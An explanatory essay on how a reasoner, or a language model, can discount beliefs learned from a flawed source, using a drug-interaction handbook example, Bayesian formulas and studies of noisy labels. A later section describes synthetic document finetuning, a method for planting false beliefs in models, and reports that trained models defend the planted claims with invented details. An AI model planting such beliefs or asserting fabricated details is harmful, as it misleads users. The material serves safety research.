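1. The reasoner's credence in A is x, so C(A) = x.
2. She learns that claims like A, when she holds them with credence x, are true with probability y. In symbols, P(A | C(A) = x) = y.
3. She does hold A with credence x, so the condition in step 2 is met. For her, the objective probability of A is therefore y.
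4. The *Principal Principle*, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis, requires her credence to match what she takes the objective probability to be. Someone who knows that a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time should be 70% confident of heads. So C(A | P(A) = y) = y.
5. Putting these together, C(A | C(A) = x and P(A | C(A) = x) = y) = y.
6. When people learn something, they should adopt the credence that they already had on the condition that it was true. Her new credence in A is therefore y.

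If a reasoner has credence x in a claim, and claims it holds with credence x are true with probability y, its credence should become y. For example, if witnesses who are 95% sure turn out to be right 70% of the time, a witness who is 95% sure that John is the murderer should become 70% sure.

The derivation rules out the principle, endorsed by some philosophers, that a credence of x should stay at x whatever else one learns about oneself. Roush keeps a weaker version, under which merely having a certain credence is no reason to change it. The witness lowers her confidence because she has learned something about confident witnesses, not because she noticed that she was confident.

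This rule can also raise confidence. Someone who is right about 90% of the things she believes with 0.7 confidence should raise her confidence in them to 0.9. The correction can differ by level of confidence, so a reasoner might need to lower her confidence in beliefs she holds at 0.95 and leave those at 0.6 unchanged. Her original judgement still counts because it determines which correction applies.

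Roush's rule also treats bad evidence and impaired reasoning alike, since y covers both, so the pharmacist doesn't have to settle which of them a training flaw resembles. Anna can follow the rule too, but she then ends up with a credence of 0.6 in the wrong dose without breaking any requirement, which is the same fault Sliwa and Horowitz found in White's rule. This fault seems acceptable, because a discounting rule can only determine how much to trust an answer, and Anna needs someone to check whether her answer is right.

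The rule is only as good as the estimate of y, and Roush expects it to help only people whose beliefs about their own reliability are sound. The estimate should reflect everything relevant the reasoner knows. If a witness stood close and had a clear view, for example, a figure for such witnesses is better than one for eyewitnesses in general. The rule is also consistent only if the reasoner is slightly unsure what her own credences are, for reasons related to the incoherence of believing oneself unreliable.

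### "You just believe that because"

People often challenge a belief by pointing to its cause. Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, gives examples such as "You're just an atheist because you were raised by atheists". The name for this challenge, "you just believe that because", comes from an earlier paper by White. Someone could likewise tell a model, "You only call these drugs safe because the handbook did."

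Having a cause can't by itself discredit a belief, since every belief has one. Nearly all of a model's beliefs come from training text. The Stanford entry on higher-order evidence describes a distinction, due to Katia Vavova and Christensen, between two policies. The first is that people should give up a belief unless they have independent reason to trust it. The second is that they should give it up only when they have independent reason to think they are mistaken. The first policy leads to scepticism about almost everything. A model that followed it would have to give up its belief about the capital of France along with what it learned from the handbook, because its training is its only basis for either. Under the second policy, the audit that found 30% of the handbook's entries wrong is a reason to discount the handbook pairs, but the model can keep its belief that Paris is the capital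 of France.

Schoenfield also shows how far a belief should fall when its source is bad. Treat the source as an instrument that gives one of two answers. Let p be the credence in A before consulting it, and r the probability that it gives the right answer, whichever answer that is. If the instrument reports A, Bayes' theorem gives

new credence = pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

If the instrument does no better than chance, r is 0.5 and the new credence is p. Someone who learns that a source is worthless should therefore return to the credence she had before consulting it, which need not be 50%. If she was 80% sure that the wall was red before entering the room, she should return to 80% after learning that her colour vision is no better than a coin toss.

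The formula matters here because the handbook's 70% accuracy is an average, and one of its two possible answers can be right much more often than the other. Suppose that 160 of the 200 pairs are safe and 40 are dangerous, and that the handbook gets 70% of each group right.

| | Handbook lists as safe | Handbook lists as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 160 safe pairs | 112 | 48 |
| 40 dangerous pairs | 12 | 28 |
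| Share of these entries that are right | 112 of 124, or 90% | 28 of 76, or 37% |

The handbook is still right on 140 of 200 pairs, or 70%. But the model's stated 90% is correct for every pair it calls safe, while a pair it calls dangerous is more likely to be safe than dangerous. A pharmacist who cut the model's confidence to 70% for every answer would be wrong about both groups. She should work out a separate figure for each answer, which needs no extra checking if her sample is large enough.

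This method works for the red wall and the handbook's false entries, but Schoenfield argues that it fails when the doubt is about reasoning. Suppose Aisha treats her judgement as an instrument that indicates whether her gauge readings support the conclusion that she has enough fuel. To return to 50% after learning about hypoxia, she must have started out 50% confident that the readings support that conclusion. But then she should be only 50% confident about the fuel when she first sees the readings, which means the readings alone don't support the conclusion. Aisha can work this out, so she can't sensibly judge that they do, and she has no such judgement to use as evidence.

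Schoenfield expects the same difficulty for versions that refer to reliability instead of rationality. As a way out, she suggests distinguishing the answer a person would give at once from the one they would give after thinking. When answering at once, the person can treat their considered answer as an instrument's reading, and stop trusting it when they learn about hypoxia. This is only a sketch, so there is still no agreed theory of why doubts about one's own reasoning should lower confidence by any particular amount. The pharmacist doesn't need one, because she can measure the model's accuracy directly.

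### Discounting the handbook beliefs

Now suppose, for simplicity, that safe and dangerous pairs are equally common, so we should discount both answers equally. The model's stated confidence is 90% for every pair.

If a pair is certainly in the handbook, then x is 0.9 and y is 0.7, so Roush's rule lowers the credence from 0.9 to 0.7. The model's answer is still more likely right than wrong, and the news about the handbook gives no reason to switch to the opposite answer.

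Often nobody will know whether the handbook covered a particular pair. If there is a 50% chance that it did, the expected reliability is

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8.

This matches the model's accuracy on the pharmacist's rough list, half of which came from the handbook. In general, if c is the chance that the handbook covered the pair, the credence should be 0.9 − 0.2c. For a pair drawn at random from all 1,000, c is 0.2 and the credence is 0.86, the model's overall accuracy.

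The drop from 0.9 to 0.7 may look too small to matter, but it has a large effect on what happens when more evidence arrives. Suppose an independent source, which is right 90% of the time, contradicts the model on a pair that the handbook covered. If the model is right, the source has made an error, which has a probability of 0.1. If the model is wrong, the source is right, which has a probability of 0.9. The new credence in the model's answer is

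0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.07 / 0.34 ≈ 0.21.

Without the discount, the same calculation gives

0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

| What the reasoner knows about the pair | Credence in the model's answer | After the source disagrees | After the source agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the flaw | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 50% chance that the handbook covered it | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
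| The handbook covered it | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.95 |

A reasoner who did not discount would be undecided between the model and the source, even though the source is nearly four times as likely to be right.

The Stanford entry on self-doubt describes a similar calculation by Andy Egan and Adam Elga. A man with a failing memory believes that a student's name is Sarah, then overhears someone call her Kate. If he has already allowed for his memory and holds the belief at 0.90, hearing this lowers his confidence much more than if he still held the belief at 0.99. The entry objects that the calculation shows how to treat new evidence after discounting, but not why he should have started at 0.90. That is a fair criticism of the memory case, but in the handbook case the check of the entries gives the reason for the initial discount.

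Disagreement is also evidence about where the model's answer came from. If the source contradicts the model on the pair with a 50% chance of being in the handbook, that chance rises to about 65%, because the model makes more errors on handbook pairs. If the source contradicted the model on several pairs involving the same drug, the pharmacist would have good reason to suspect that the handbook had covered that drug's other pairs too.

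All these figures assume that the source's errors are independent of the handbook's. If the source had copied the handbook, its agreement should leave the credence at 0.7 instead of raising it to 0.95.

A pharmacist can also discount too much, for example by correcting for the same flaw twice. If the model has already lowered its stated confidence to 70% because of the flaw, and she takes off another 20 points, she ends up at 50% for answers that are right 70% of the time. She can avoid this with Roush's rule if she estimates y afresh for the confidence the model now states.

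Another approach is to discount every answer. Someone who hears that "the training data were flawed", but not which part, might cut their confidence in all 1,000 answers to 70%. The 800 answers unrelated to the handbook are right 90% of the time, so 70% would be 20 points too low for them. The Brier score for the whole list would rise from 0.122 to 0.146, which is worse than ignoring the flaw.

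## What a system cannot learn about its errors from its own beliefs

The discount from 90% to 70% depended on a figure from outside the model, which the pharmacist got by having someone look up a sample of handbook pairs. Asking the model how often it is wrong, or which of its sources were bad, usually doesn't work, though it would be much easier. There are four separate reasons for this. Each can be overcome, but nearly always only with information that didn't come from the flawed source.

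### Holding a belief and doubting it

The philosopher Roy Sorensen used the term *anti-expert* for someone who believes a certain claim if it is false and doesn't believe it if it is true. You can consistently think this of somebody else, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-doubt explains that you can't consistently think it of yourself if you know what you believe. Suppose you know you believe that two drugs are safe together. To think you are an anti-expert about this, you would also have to believe that they are not safe together. If you know you don't believe they are safe, you would have to believe that they are.

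The same problem arises with much milder doubts. Let C(q) be a reasoner's credence in a claim q, and suppose it is above 0.99. Suppose she also gives a probability of more than 5% to the following:

(C(q) > 0.99 and q is false) or (C(q) < 0.01 and q is true).

1. She knows that her credence is above 0.99, so she gives the second half no probability.
2. For the same reason, she thinks the first half is true exactly when q is false.
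3. So she must give a probability of more than 5% to q being false.
4. Her credence in q must then be below 0.95, but it is above 0.99.

The conflict remains even if the reasoner has good but imperfect knowledge of her own credences. It also isn't specific to 5%. A coherent reasoner who knows that her credence in a claim is 0.9 must assign a probability of exactly 10% to being wrong about it.

This limits what a model's reports can reveal about its error rate. The model in the handbook example is 90% confident in each of its 200 answers on handbook pairs. If its beliefs are coherent and it has accurate beliefs about its own confidence, it must expect 20 answers to be wrong, but 60 are. Its estimate of the number of errors only restates its confidence. Real models aren't perfectly coherent, so one might state 90% confidence in every answer and then estimate that a third of them are wrong.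 That inconsistency would reveal a problem, but not which figure to believe.

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, proved limits on how mistaken someone can reasonably believe she is about a subject. They distinguish news that a faculty is unreliable, meaning it doesn't track the truth well, from news that it is anti-reliable, meaning it tends to give wrong answers. They think someone who learns that a faculty of hers is anti-reliable should change her belief and conclude only that she *has been* an anti-expert.

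The Stanford entry objects that this leaves her without a reason to change, because if only her past self was an anti-expert, nothing is wrong with what she believes now. Other philosophers think the evidence could be strong enough to justify the incoherent belief. They imagine a neurologist who has many times watched a device make people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when their brains are not in it. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that real people can become more rational by calling themselves anti-experts.

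If we could find anti-experts, people who are reliably wrong, we could learn from them by reversing their answers. But *How I learned to stop worrying and ignore unwelcome epistemic company* argues that such people are incredibly rare, and that merely unreliable people are common but their answers tell us little.

Roush gives the most useful reply to the coherence problem. Her rule treats reliability as an objective probability, so "of the handbook answers I give at 90%, 70% are right" describes a track record. Coherence governs how a person's credences fit together, but it doesn't by itself determine how they must relate to objective probabilities. So a reasoner can have a credence of 0.9 in q, be 99% sure that she has that credence, and think it more likely than not that such claims are true only 70% of the time. This is coherent as long as she is even slightly uncertain about her credence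 or her reliability.

She can't reasonably stay in that state, and Roush's rule gives the credence she should move to. This seems to answer the objection to Egan and Elga, since the reasoner now has a reason to change her belief, but someone still has to find the reliability figure that the rule uses.

Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, avoids the problem differently, by treating the doubt as doubt about what one *should* believe. In his example, he is certain that his credence in a thesis is 0.7, but not that 0.7 is the credence his evidence supports. He thinks there is a 75% chance that it is and a 25% chance that his evidence supports 0.6 instead. These numbers are coherent. This approach describes doubts about reasoning well, but it helps less with a bad source. If the handbook was the model's only evidence about a pair, 90% may be exactly what its evidence supported.

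### Grading one's own answers

Suppose the model marks its 1,000 answers by checking each against its own beliefs. It will score 1,000 out of 1,000. In fact it is right on 860, but it would have got the same score if it had been right on 500. Bayes' theorem shows why it learns nothing:

new odds of being reliable = old odds × P(perfect score | reliable) / P(perfect score | unreliable).

Both probabilities are 1, so the odds don't change. Treating such a score as evidence of reliability is bootstrapping, the same problem that counted against level-splitting.

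The Stanford entry gives the example of a doctor who has evidence that he is unreliable. He judges each of his past decisions by how confident he is in it, finds that his record is excellent, and concludes that the record outweighs the evidence against him. Sliwa and Horowitz's rule forbids this because it requires him to allow for his unreliability each time he judges a decision. If he expects to be right 60% of the time, he should count each decision as 60% likely to be right. His record then comes out at 60%, the figure he started with.

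According to the entry, it is less clear that the rule stops someone who starts with no evidence about her reliability. A model that has never received any information about its handbook is in roughly that position.

Self-grading also distorts comparisons with others. If the model graded a completely accurate reference book on the 200 handbook pairs, it would give itself 100% and the book 70%, because it would disagree with 60 of the book's entries.

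A check is informative only if the model is more likely to fail it when its answer is wrong. Marking against an independent answer key meets this condition. Recalling a dose from the same handbook entry twice doesn't, but working it out again by a different method can, because the second calculation is unlikely to produce the same wrong number.

### Estimating error rates from the flawed text

A statistician might hope to do better by ignoring the model's opinions and looking for signs of error in the training text itself. Suppose a corpus contains a very large number of yes/no entries, and half of them are "yes". This fits a world in which half the true answers are yes and the corpus has no errors. It fits another world just as well, in which 60% of the true answers are yes, the corpus records 30% of these as "no", and it records 20% of the true noes as "yes". The share of "yes" entries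 in that world is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.5.

In the second world 26% of the entries are wrong. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would only make the 50% estimate more precise.

In general, let s be the share of true answers that are yes, e₁ the rate at which the corpus turns a true yes into "no", and e₀ the rate at which it turns a true no into "yes". Then

share recorded as "yes" = s(1 − e₁) + (1 − s)e₀.

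This is one equation with three unknowns, so different values of each unknown can produce the same data. Statisticians say such quantities are not *identifiable*.

The difficulty is well known in machine learning, where a *label* is the answer recorded for an example and a noisy label is one that may be wrong. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) shows that it arises even for a single question. If the recorded answer is "yes" 70% of the time, the true answer could be yes with certainty and a 30% error rate, or yes with a probability of 70% and error rates of 10% for true yeses and about 23% for true noes. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains that someone who knows the error rates can recover the true probabilities from enough noisy data, but that no amount of noisy data is enough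 to recover both the error rates and the true probabilities without further assumptions.

A system usually cannot identify even the best guess on each question from its own beliefs. Suppose that 47% of the entries on some group of questions are "yes". If the corpus has no errors, the best guess is no. But if 30% of true yeses are recorded as "no" and 20% of true nos as "yes", the true share of yeses is (0.47 − 0.2) / 0.5, or 54%, so the best guess is yes.

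*Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (Bakshi and Maity, 2023) proves that the only exception is a question with two possible answers that are equally often correct, assuming that error rates don't vary from question to question and aren't too high. One can then answer "yes" whenever the entries on questions of that kind are "yes" more often than entries in general. In the paper's simulation, this method matched a classifier trained on the true labels once it had 2,500 examples. When the true answers were split 35% to 65%, a gap remained even in large samples. Nobody can tell from the noisy labels alone whether the true answers are balanced, as the two worlds above illustrate.

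The simplest way to recover the error rates is to find examples whose true answers are certain, called *anchor points*. *Dual T* (2020) describes them as a widely used assumption. If the corpus has "no" for 30 of 100 entries whose true answer is known to be yes, then e₁ is about 30%. A similar check on known noes gives e₀, and the equation then gives s. This works only if the corpus is as accurate on the anchor points as elsewhere, but the easiest facts to be certain of are the best-known ones, which a corpus probably also gets right most often.

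The other main way is to collect several labels for each question. Liu and colleagues prove that three are both necessary and sufficient in the general case. The labels must be informative, must have the same error rates, and must make their errors independently once the true answer is fixed. *InstanT* (2023) gives a short version of the argument that two are too few. Both labels say "yes" equally often, so the second adds only one new fact, which is how often they say "yes" together. That makes two equations for three unknowns. A third label supplies the third equation. Some invented worlds show the difference:

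| World | One label says "yes" | Two labels both say "yes" | Three labels all say "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% true yeses, no errors | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% true yeses, 25.5% errors either way | 50% | 31% | 21.5% |
| 60% true yeses, 30% of them recorded as "no", 20% of noes recorded as "yes" | 50% | 31% | 20.9% |

Two labels rule out the error-free world here, but only the third label separates the last two worlds. Detecting the difference of 0.6 points would take many thousands of questions, so what is identifiable in theory may still be hard to estimate.

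Even three labels leave one ambiguity, because a fourth world would produce exactly the same figures as the last row. In that world, 40% of true answers are yes, each labeller reports 80% of these as "no", and each reports 70% of the noes as "yes". No number of labels can rule out this mirror image, so one has to assume that the labellers aren't wrong more often than they're right, which is usually reasonable.

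Independence is a much more serious problem. Suppose someone gets three labels by asking three language models that have all copied the handbook. The models will always agree, so whatever the handbook's true error rate, their answers will look like the first row of the table and the method will estimate an error rate of zero. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that artificially added labels are likely to become dependent, because different models go through similar training.

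They also describe ways to work with only one label per question. If very similar examples have the same true answer, the labels of an example's two nearest neighbours can serve as extra labels for it. Earlier research on image data found that this condition held for over 99% of examples when researchers measured similarity with a system trained on clean labels, and for around 80% with one trained on noisy labels. A pharmacist could likewise compare drugs of the same class, but this fails if the handbook contains the same error about the whole class.

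Text contains much more than isolated yes/no entries, and the way facts fit together can reveal errors. But errors that follow a consistent false rule can fit together as well as true statements do. This would explain why Krestnikov's small models showed a preference for the truth only when the errors in their training data were random.

### Judging a source by beliefs taken from it

People often judge a source by what it says. If a stranger tells you that the Earth is flat, you will probably trust the stranger less. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes both this effect and the reverse, in which people's trust in a source affects how much weight they give its message.

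Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare two mathematical versions of this strategy. The first, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, assumes that a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. Let h be the reasoner's credence in a claim, r the probability that the source is reliable, and a the probability that a random source would assert the claim. If the source asserts it, then

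new r = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a).

Suppose the model is 90% confident that a pair of drugs is safe, thinks the handbook is equally likely to be reliable or random, and sets a at 0.5. The handbook lists the pair as safe, so the model's trust in it rises from 50% to 0.45 / 0.70, or 64%. If another source lists the pair as dangerous, the model's trust in that source falls from 50% to 17%.

The model's trust in the handbook should have stayed at 50%. Its belief came from the handbook, so the entry would have matched whether or not the handbook was reliable. Raising its trust would have been sensible if the belief had come from somewhere else. The formula goes wrong because it assumes that the source's reliability has no bearing on whether the claim is true. When a reasoner's only ground for the claim is that source, how likely the claim is to be true depends on how reliable the source is.

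The second version, by Erik Olsson, allows any degree of reliability from always right to always wrong. It is less crude, but it has the same trouble. Suppose the model applies it to all 200 handbook pairs, holding each of its beliefs at 90%. The handbook agrees every time, so the model will come to regard it as almost perfectly reliable. A source that is always right agrees on only 140 pairs. The degree of reliability that best fits this is 75%, because a source that is right 75% of the time would agree with beliefs that are right 90% of the time in

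0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

of cases. The model therefore ends up trusting the flawed source more than the perfect one.

Under Olsson's version, a reasoner can also come to see a source as anti-reliable and then treat its assertion of a claim as evidence against that claim. Merdes and colleagues find it troubling that a reasoner's starting beliefs can determine whether evidence counts for or against a claim, and they conclude that neither version solves the bootstrapping problem for testimony.

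Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated what happens when many reasoners use Olsson's strategy. Groups of 30, 60 or 90 agents, all initially undecided, tried to work out whether a single claim was true. Over 50 rounds, they received evidence from the world, which was right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time depending on the run, and told their neighbours what they thought once they were sure enough. Some agents adjusted their trust in each source according to whether it agreed with them. Others assumed throughout that every source was right 66% of the time. Each agent had a "shadow" that saw the same evidence from the world but never communicated.

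The agents that adjusted their trust were about as accurate as those that didn't. They were also more likely to polarise, meaning that a group ended with at least one agent over 99.9% sure that the claim was true and another just as sure that it was false. Shadows, which never communicated with other agents, never polarised when their trust was fixed, but some groups of them did when they adjusted it. Communication increased polarisation more than adjusting trust did, and the two together increased it by more than the sum of their separate effects, especially in large groups.

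These agents gained almost nothing by using their own beliefs to judge sources, even though they started neutral and received some evidence directly from the world. A model that took its beliefs from the source it is judging is in a worse position. However, the simulations involve a single claim and very simple agents, and Hahn and colleagues note that the strategy improves accuracy under some conditions.

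An *outcome-based* strategy, by contrast, checks results against what actually happened. Before selling a pregnancy test, for example, its makers try it on many women and compare the results with who turns out to be pregnant, without relying on anyone's prior opinion about who is pregnant. This strategy requires repeated, observable outcomes, so it can't be used for one-off questions such as who committed a particular murder.

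A rough guess about reliability can still work when no outcomes are available. A reasoner's beliefs will converge on the truth even if she misjudges how strong each piece of evidence is, provided that the pieces are independent and she is right about whether each one supports or counts against the claim. For example, someone who starts undecided and assumes that each source is right 66% of the time will be 88% confident after three independent sources agree. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, also identify conditions in which no strategy will help.

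### What internal checks can still find

A contradiction between a model's beliefs proves that at least one is mistaken, and it can be found without knowing the correct answers. Suppose a model is 90% confident that two drugs are safe together but, when the question is worded differently, 80% confident that they are dangerous. The two figures should add up to 100%, so their total of 170% is 70 points too high whether or not the drugs are safe together.

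Contradictions also give a minimum number of errors. Suppose the pharmacist asks about all 1,000 pairs again with the drug names in reverse order, and the model changes its answer on 50 of them. At least 50 of the 2,000 answers must be wrong. The contradictions don't limit the number of errors on the other 950 pairs, because the model may have given the same wrong answer both times.

Consistency checks can help choose what to look up. A model might accept that one drug blocks the enzyme that clears another from the body, that this raises the second drug to a toxic level, and that the two are safe together. Those beliefs can't all be true. But the model can't safely resolve the conflict by itself, because it could make its beliefs consistent by dropping the true one about the enzyme and keeping the false handbook entry that says the drugs are safe together.

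Newer models seem to be more coherent, so they may well show fewer of these warnings even if they have just as many false beliefs. The handbook's 60 wrong entries will produce contradictions only where the model also learned something that conflicts with them.

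## Telling the model that its data were flawed

A model can't find most of its false beliefs by checking them against its other beliefs, but someone who knows about the flaw can tell the model about it. Suppose the pharmacist tells the model which pairs the handbook covered and that 30% of the handbook's entries are wrong. The model should then lower its confidence on those pairs from 90% to 70% and leave its other 800 answers unchanged.

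To test whether real models respond like this, researchers need false beliefs whose origin they know. The usual solution is to plant them.

### Planting a false belief

According to *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), alignment researchers now widely use *synthetic document finetuning*, the technique behind the false baking temperature, often to build models with known faults that they can study. The version that Slocum and colleagues used has four steps:

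1. The researchers describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the false claim is true, including background and consequences.
2. A language model thinks of documents that might appear in such a world, such as textbooks and news articles, then writes and revises them.
3. The researchers put a fixed marker at the top of each document and mix 40,000 of the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without this step, the trained model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
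4. They train the model to predict the text, much as in pretraining.

The documents for one claim contained about 20 million tokens, although models typically began to adopt a claim after 1 to 5 million.

The team planted 24 false claims in the open model Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and sorted them into four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Example of a planted claim | What it conflicts with |
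|---|---|---|
| Events after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some of the training text |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Scientific knowledge, on a closer look |
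| Absurd claims | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The first grade is the weakest test because the model often favoured the false version before any extra training. True events such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria were surprising, so a claim that they had not happened seemed more likely.

For comparison, the team put each false claim in the system prompt of a model that had not been trained on it, choosing the most convincing of 20 versions. Both kinds of model used the false claims in practical tasks, and they behaved differently only when someone challenged the claims.

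### Warnings, criticism and debate

In the most direct test, Slocum and colleagues told the model "You were just finetuned on something false" and instructed it to answer from common sense and first principles, not from what it had been taught. Another language model then judged whether each answer matched the false claim or the truth. The warning reduced false answers only slightly in the trained models but substantially in the prompted ones.

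One planted claim was that Kansas voters had passed an amendment in August 2022 removing abortion rights from the state constitution, when they had actually rejected it. After the warning, the trained model still wrote that "according to verified information, the amendment was passed", and gave the invented result of 52% to 48%. The prompted model answered that the amendment had failed.

The team then showed models a passage stating the planted claim, told them that a different model with some false beliefs had written it, and asked what was wrong with it. The trained models usually missed the false claim unless it was absurd. The Kansas model quibbled about whether a court had blocked a six-week abortion ban, but repeated that the amendment had passed. Attributing the passage to another model sometimes worked better than attributing it to the model being asked.

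In a third test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the planted claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while trained models mostly kept it and often tried to persuade Claude. Some of Claude's arguments were poor. In the Kansas debate, it objected that a four-point margin was too narrow to change the law so quickly, but a narrow majority can still win a referendum. The trained model replied with invented details about high turnout in rural counties. A model that kept a true belief under the same pressure would deserve credit, so this test shows how firmly the models held their beliefs more than how badly they reasoned.

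Pointing out facts that conflicted with a planted claim didn't help much either, because the models usually found some vague way to accept both.

Training instilled the absurd claims less firmly. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. This model only partly believed the law by the definition of belief used so far, which requires the same preference across different tasks.

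The trained models did give far fewer false answers when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. In the reverse experiment, the search returned a detailed account of the false claim to a model that had never been trained on that claim. For most grades of claim, the false account was about as persuasive as the true one. So the models were responding to an authoritative document, whether or not it was right. A pharmacist who gives a model the correct entry for a drug pair can expect it to change its answer, but the model might change it just as readily if she gave it the wrong entry.

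### Asking the model to name the falsehood

A model told that its data were flawed may still be unable to tell the pharmacist which of its beliefs came from the bad source. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been trained on false information and asked them to identify it. Some models named the right subject when the training text contained only the synthetic documents, but adding ordinary web pages and the fixed marker almost eliminated this ability.

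Even the successes were less impressive than they look, because models named the planted subject about as often when the researchers said that the recent training information was *true*. The models had evidently not noticed that the information was false, and named the subject because they had just been trained on thousands of documents about it.

Asking the model whether it had any "surprising beliefs" often revealed the planted claim, because the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. A dry reference book that misstates drug interactions would lack such words, so the question would not reveal its errors in the same way.

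### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning might help a model detect that a planted claim fits badly with its other knowledge. Slocum and colleagues tested this on six planted claims from the three less plausible grades, using Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. They varied the length of its reasoning in four ways, such as asking for up to 30 steps or forcing it to use a fixed number of tokens. They also told the model to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and whether that knowledge contradicted other facts.

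Longer reasoning made almost no difference, up to about 1,200 tokens, after which the model began to repeat itself. It switched between the falsehood and the truth during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. With the absurd claims it usually switched to the truth, but with more plausible claims it usually switched to the falsehood. In one case the model recalled that people commonly recommend baking cakes at 350°F, weighed this against the planted 450°F, and chose 450°F.

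The team suggests that training for reasoning may not reward models for questioning what they firmly believe. This seems plausible, since most maths and coding problems don't require doubting any well-established fact. If so, the result reflects how developers trained these models more than what reasoning could achieve.

### Warnings inside the training text

A warning might work better if the model received it while learning the false claim. Slocum and colleagues tested this by adding a notice to the top of every synthetic document, saying that the document was "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version also listed which parts of the document were false.

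The notices weakened the model's belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the others. When shown the same documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, the model easily identified them as false, but it didn't seem to apply that judgement during training.

Knowing about synthetic document finetuning didn't protect models from it either. Researchers trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an Anthropic blog post about the technique, then used the technique to plant a claim. The model believed the claim as firmly as one that hadn't been trained on the paraphrases.

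One approach that did work was to train the model on conversations with an instruction to *pretend* that a false account was true, then remove the instruction. The model no longer believed the account. The researchers think it learned the material as part of a role, which it dropped when the instruction disappeared.

These results suggest that a retraction notice printed in the handbook might not have stopped the model from learning the entries. Developers probably can't rely on labels to protect a model from a discredited source.

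### Do models learn which sources to trust?

Someone who keeps finding mistakes in a reference book will start to doubt its other entries. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) looked at whether Pythia, an early open model with 2.8 billion parameters, similarly learns to rely less on sources that have been unreliable.

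Researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. Short definitions identified the person behind each alias and began with one of two tags, which were random strings of letters. In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag always agreed with separate questions and answers about the person, while those with the other tag never did. For example, a reliable definition might identify "xyz" as Cleopatra, and a separate answer would describe xyz as a queen.

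The second stage defined new aliases, some with each tag, but included no questions or answers about them. Afterwards, the model answered questions about these aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The tags themselves were arbitrary, so the difference must have come from how reliable each had been in the first stage. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model may infer how reliable a source is because this would explain the earlier training data.

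The effect was small but statistically significant, and it grew with model size. But it disappeared when the definitions put the person's name before the alias. In one test, the model also learned more from a new tag than from the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why.

In a more realistic setting, Slocum and colleagues found little sign that citing credible sources makes models more likely to believe a claim. They rewrote their synthetic documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and the models adopted the false claims about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

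The two studies are compatible because Krasheninnikov's tags predicted which definitions would be useful in later training, whereas the names in the synthetic documents had no such link to usefulness, and none of those documents contradicted each other. A model might therefore learn to distrust the handbook if its training text also contained correct information about many of the same drug pairs. That distrust could in principle extend to rare pairs that only the handbook covers, but the effect is small and it would be unwise to rely on it.

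### Using a reliability figure

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a distinction from earlier work between misjudging how reliable a source is and failing to use a correct estimate of its reliability. If a model had only the first problem, the pharmacist could solve it by giving the model the correct figure for the source's reliability.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested the second problem. They gave small Qwen and Gemma models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with a hint from a source whose accuracy they stated. Suppose the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. Bayes' theorem says that the hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer, log(p / (1 − p)), by

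log(3r / (1 − r)).

At 25% accuracy the source is only guessing, so the change should be zero. Below 25%, the hint is evidence *against* the suggested answer.

Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the researchers said that the source was right 25% of the time, or never. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89 units, but it increased by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

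Even when the source was described as a malicious actor trying to mislead them, the models still shifted towards its answer by about 0.44 on average. That would raise an option they would otherwise choose 25% of the time to about 34%. The models did move away from an option when a professor said it was wrong, so they could use negative information when someone stated it plainly, but they failed to when they had to work it out from the source's reliability.

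These models have only about 2 billion parameters. Larger ones may do much better, but some still have this problem. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked larger models to write summaries from two sources and ignore the unreliable one. In one pairing, the unreliable source still influenced 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How confidence responds to a challenge

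The experiments with planted claims recorded models' answers but not their confidence. Other studies measured confidence directly and found that some models were too easily swayed and others too resistant to change.

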